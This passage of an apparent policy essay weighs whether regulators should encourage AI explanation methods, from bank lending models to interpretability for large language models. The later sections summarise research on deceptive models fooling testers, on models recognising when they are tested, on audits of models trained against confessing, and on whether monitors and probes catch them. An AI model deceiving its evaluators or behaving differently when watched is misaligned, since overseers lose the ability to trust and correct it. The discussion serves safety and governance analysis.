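| NIST | Voluntary framework | Describes benefits for debugging, monitoring and audits |
| EDPS | Guidance for EU institutions | Treats explainability as indispensable; suggests considering LIME or SHAP |
| IAIS | Guidance for insurance supervisors | Expects meaningful explanations; offers Shapley values or LIME as a possible condition of deployment |
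| US federal agencies | Guidance without enforceable standards | Mentions interpretability measures as one option |
| Canada | Supervisory guideline, effective May 2027 | Expects a suitable level of explainability; names no method |
| UK | Supervisory principles from 2023 | Count a lack of explainability towards a model's complexity |
| Singapore | Supervisory guidelines, in phases from October 2027 | Draft listed explainability among controls that should match the risk |

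Banks in different countries could therefore need different evidence for the same boosted-tree model. A Canadian bank would have to decide how explainable the model should be for lending and show its supervisor how it had applied that standard. A US bank could rely on comparisons with other models and with actual defaults, without calculating SHAP scores. It would still have to meet any separate legal duty to give customers reasons for a refusal.

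## Whether regulators should encourage explanation methods

From May 2027, Canada's supervisor will expect banks to decide how explainable each new AI model needs to be, while the US agencies have dropped most of their guidance on the subject. The choice between these approaches depends on whether explanation methods prevent more harm than they cost, and on whether banks would use them enough without any pressure. The argument for encouraging them runs as follows:

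1. Tests of a model's outputs cover only the conditions that someone tested.
2. Explanations can show why a model fails, and can point to failures that nobody has tested for.
3. Firms invest too little in explanations, because other people bear much of the harm from faulty models.
4. Regulators should therefore encourage firms to use explanation methods alongside testing.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

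Testing shows only how a system handles the cases tested. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained, for example, did much worse on X-rays from a new hospital system. Most explanations have the same limit, because they describe only the cases that someone chose to explain. When Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag in the training images, heatmaps of images without the tag did not reveal the fault. Readable models are an exception, since an additive model's curves show how it treats every value of an input, including values that nobody tested.

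There is better evidence that explanations help people find the causes of known failures than that they reveal unknown ones. Heatmaps did expose a model's reliance on a copyright tag, which nobody had suspected, but in most of the experiments, people needed some idea of the fault before an explanation helped.

The claim about investment rests on economic reasoning. Suppose a fault costs a bank £200,000 in lost business and costs wrongly refused applicants £400,000. A check that would reveal the fault costs £300,000. The check is worth doing for society as a whole, but the bank would lose £100,000 by paying for it.

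Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on AI safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but questions whether the industry should police itself, and argues that regulation can change which uses of a technology the market rewards. Neither measured how much firms spend on explanations.

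Firms also have their own reasons to invest in explanation methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that banks and insurers are wary of models they don't understand, so better explanations would let them use AI more widely. However, a firm can profit from an explanation that reassures customers without revealing any faults in the system.

Even if firms invest too little in explanation methods, they would invest too little in ordinary testing for the same reason. Instead of encouraging explanation methods, a regulator could make the bank compensate people it wrongly refused. The £300,000 check would then save the bank £600,000, and the bank could choose whichever method found faults most cheaply. This would work only if someone could identify the wrongful refusals, which is difficult when applicants don't know why the bank turned them down.

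The argument also assumes that regulators can encourage useful explanations without encouraging useless ones. Several of the objections challenge this assumption.

### False assurance and the case for relying on tests

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of individual predictions can mislead doctors. A heatmap may highlight the right part of a chest X-ray without showing whether the network responded to a cloudy patch in the lung or to the outline of the heart beside it. A doctor is likely to assume that the network used the same feature they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and caution against requiring clinical AI to be explainable.

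They accept that explanations can still help developers and auditors who are studying a model as a whole, so their objection applies most strongly to showing explanations to doctors who are making a decision. But the dog-breed experiments showed that heatmaps can also fail to help people who test models. A regulator should ask for evidence that an explanation improves the decisions of the people who will use it.

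A more general objection is that good performance matters more than good reasons. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor similarly criticises the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding it. He adds that many effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers, don't involve looking inside the model.

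The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a good argument against London's view. The pattern held for past patients, so a test on their records would not have revealed the problem. A trial might have, but only by withholding intensive care from people who needed it. Researchers could find the danger by reading the model, without putting anyone at risk. This argument works only where experts know what a sensible model should look like, and Amsterdam's welfare staff did not know this.

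### Burdens on applicants and firms

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubt that a right to an explanation protects people much. To benefit, a person has to know about the right, understand the explanation and find the time to contest the decision. Edwards and Veale compare this with online privacy, where people are supposed to protect themselves by reading and consenting to privacy policies. They see more promise in measures that don't depend on individuals, such as impact assessments and certification.

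Suppose a fault in its model leads a bank to wrongly refuse loans to 1,000 people, and 5% of them successfully challenge the decision. Fifty people get their loans, 950 don't, and the model may still have the fault. An auditor who found the fault and made the bank repair it would also protect future applicants.

Applicants know things that an auditor doesn't, such as whether the bank recorded their income correctly. Most people in the FCA's trial spotted such errors. Individual explanations are therefore useful for correcting records but a poor substitute for supervision.

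Firms may also treat explanations as a formality. A bank could run SHAP on every model, file the charts and change nothing. It could also choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, as Bordt and colleagues fear. A regulator could make this harder by asking what the explanations led the bank to investigate, what it changed, and how the model performed when retested. A bank with a sound model might have no faults to report, so the regulator would also need to check that the bank's tools could have found one.

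Loss of accuracy is a serious objection only to rules that require simpler models, because a post hoc explanation leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that banning complex models could prevent banks and insurers from managing their risks better. They also note, citing a report by Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models don't always predict more accurately.

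Explanations can expose trade secrets. In the earlier audit example, the nearest counterfactual changed the inputs in proportion to the model's weights. A competitor who knew that the model was linear could learn the bank's relative weights from that one explanation. The risk depends on who receives the explanation. A developer's own debugging discloses nothing to outsiders, and a regulator can bind auditors to confidentiality. The bank can usually give an applicant a useful reason without stating exactly how much every input would have to change.

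Compliance costs fall most heavily on small firms. A review that cost every bank £200,000 would add £2 per loan for a bank that makes 100,000 loans and £200 per loan for one that makes 1,000. Scaling requirements to a model's risk would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a small lender's credit model can harm each applicant as much as a large lender's. Regulators would also need to train staff to assess firms' explanations, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect to be difficult because even readable models can be hard to understand.

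### The 2025 dispute over advanced models

Researchers disagree about whether examining the inside of a large language model can ever give reliable assurance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Testing a language model's answers is not enough to rule out deception, because a deceptive model could also deceive its testers.

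Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would detect a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He bet strongly that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he urged companies and academics to work faster.

He asked little of governments. He opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it was not yet clear what they should have to do. He proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years and therefore more time for interpretability research. He encouraged more academics to enter the field but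 did not ask for public funding.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour, but argued that interpretability has equally deep problems. Its tools introduce errors, and researchers cannot easily prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because they may have missed one. Nanda later noted that he had written the post against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made.

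Nanda still wanted interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect methods, because it may catch problems that other tests miss. Suppose tests of a model's answers miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, 10% of deceptive models get past both. But if the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20% get past both. A regulator therefore needs to know how often a tool catches what other tests miss, which its overall success rate doesn't show.

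In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they covered. A third argued that a commercial model's activations may be more revealing than its answers, because companies train their products heavily to sound friendly. The AuditBench results give this idea little support so far, since internal tools made the auditing agent slightly less successful on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

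In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called for less investment in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's individual neurons and circuits do. They compared it to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule in the air. They also doubted that anyone could compress terabytes of model weights into an explanation that is short enough to understand but still covers the rare cases that often matter most for safety.

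This argument is a strong reason to doubt that a model can be explained both briefly and completely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a single failure can be explained. For example, when Anthropic's researchers asked why a model answered English messages in Russian, they needed only enough detail to find the faulty training data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the poor track record of explanation methods. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind also found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's other evidence is more selective. They cited heatmaps that barely depend on the model's weights, which is a problem with Guided Backprop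 but not with plain gradients.

They still supported some work on a model's internals, preferring a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but later work has moved in a similar direction. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which also read patterns across many neurons. According to Wiblin, the podcast's host, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model recognised when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

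Anthropic's team still does not consider its tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. This counts against Amodei's 2027 target, though not necessarily his longer forecast, and suggests he was right to oppose a legal requirement for scans.

### The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing

In June 2026, Amodei asked for much stricter rules, but not for compulsory interpretability. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Now that the risks were clearer, he wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. His section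 on regulation does not mention interpretability.

The more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay does not either. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, but Anthropic did not specify whether this access includes their weights or activations.

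The framework could still lead evaluators to use interpretability tools. One option would let a government agency act if an evaluator lacked enough time or access for a proper evaluation. An evaluator investigating deception could argue that it needed to see the model's activations. But an evaluator that relied entirely on the model's answers could also meet the requirements.

The proposals have drawn criticism for other reasons. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had published a rival proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal gave much more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on how to measure the risks or who would assess them. Without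 agreed measurements, a requirement to use interpretability would be even harder to enforce than a requirement to test.

In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and slower development overall. Interpretability is not one of the five, although he wrote in the introduction that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, which could make internal investigations easier than METR's short visit to OpenAI did.

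### What public research programmes have achieved

Regulators and governments can also support explanation methods by paying for research. Firms may leave some useful research undone because their discoveries can help competitors.

DARPA's XAI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded teams to build AI systems that could explain themselves while remaining accurate, and to test the explanations on users. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the results. The about 12,700 people in the user studies generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of understanding them could make people perform worse. The programme also produced a public toolkit, but no explanation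 method that worked for every purpose.

The studies of users were probably as valuable as the new methods, because they showed when explanations help.

The EU's plans were less specific. In 2018, the European Commission planned to invest about €1.5 billion in AI research and innovation by the end of 2020, but it did not set a separate budget for explainable AI or a way to measure whether the research reduced bias or error. The European Research Council has funded work on explainable AI, including a project called XAI, which the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led from 2019. Such projects can produce better methods, but a regulator would still need trials on real faults to know which ones to recommend.

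### Comparing the instruments

Funding research is the gentlest form of encouragement, and prescribing simple models is the most forceful:

| Instrument | Likely benefit | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Methods and tests that any firm or auditor can use | Public money | Researchers produce new methods without testing them on real faults |
| Recommended measures | Firms learn about useful methods and can choose what suits them | Staff time | Firms ignore the advice or use a popular tool that doesn't suit the task |
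| Credit for using tested tools | Firms have a reason to use tools that find faults | Building the tests and keeping them secret | Tools find planted faults but miss real ones |
| Conditions on deployment | Reluctant firms have to act | Compliance work and delays | Firms produce explanations that satisfy the rule but reveal nothing |
| Prescribed simple models | Reviewers can read the model's actual calculation | Lower accuracy on some tasks | The model is readable but still biased, as in Amsterdam |

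Giving credit for tested tools is the least familiar of these instruments. A regulator could plant secret faults in a set of models and measure how often a bank's tool finds them. Suppose the tool flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. If 10 of the bank's 100 models are faulty, the tool will flag 8 of them and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings will be right, so the bank should investigate a flagged model before rejecting it. The other 74 models will include 2 faulty ones, so the bank also can't treat a pass as proof that a model is sound.

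The credit could be less paperwork or a faster review. The bank should still have to compare its estimates with actual defaults, and compare its error rates between groups, because those tests can find faults that the tool misses. The planted faults would also have to vary, since explanation methods that detected a hospital tag often missed a blurred background.

Recommended measures impose little burden and are easy to withdraw if a method proves unreliable. Conditions on deployment are harder to justify, but they make more sense for a lending model with named inputs than for a language model, because the tools for examining a language model's internals are still changing quickly. Rudin's case for readable models is also strongest for lending, where a regulator could require a bank to try such a model first and justify choosing a more complex one. Unlike a ban on complex models, this would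 still let the bank use one that is more accurate.

If a regulator sets a condition, it should specify what the bank must demonstrate rather than which method to use. A bank could satisfy a rule requiring SHAP just by running the software. It would be harder to satisfy with a chart alone if the rule required the bank to show how well its chosen tool finds planted faults, and such a rule would still make sense after a better method replaced SHAP.
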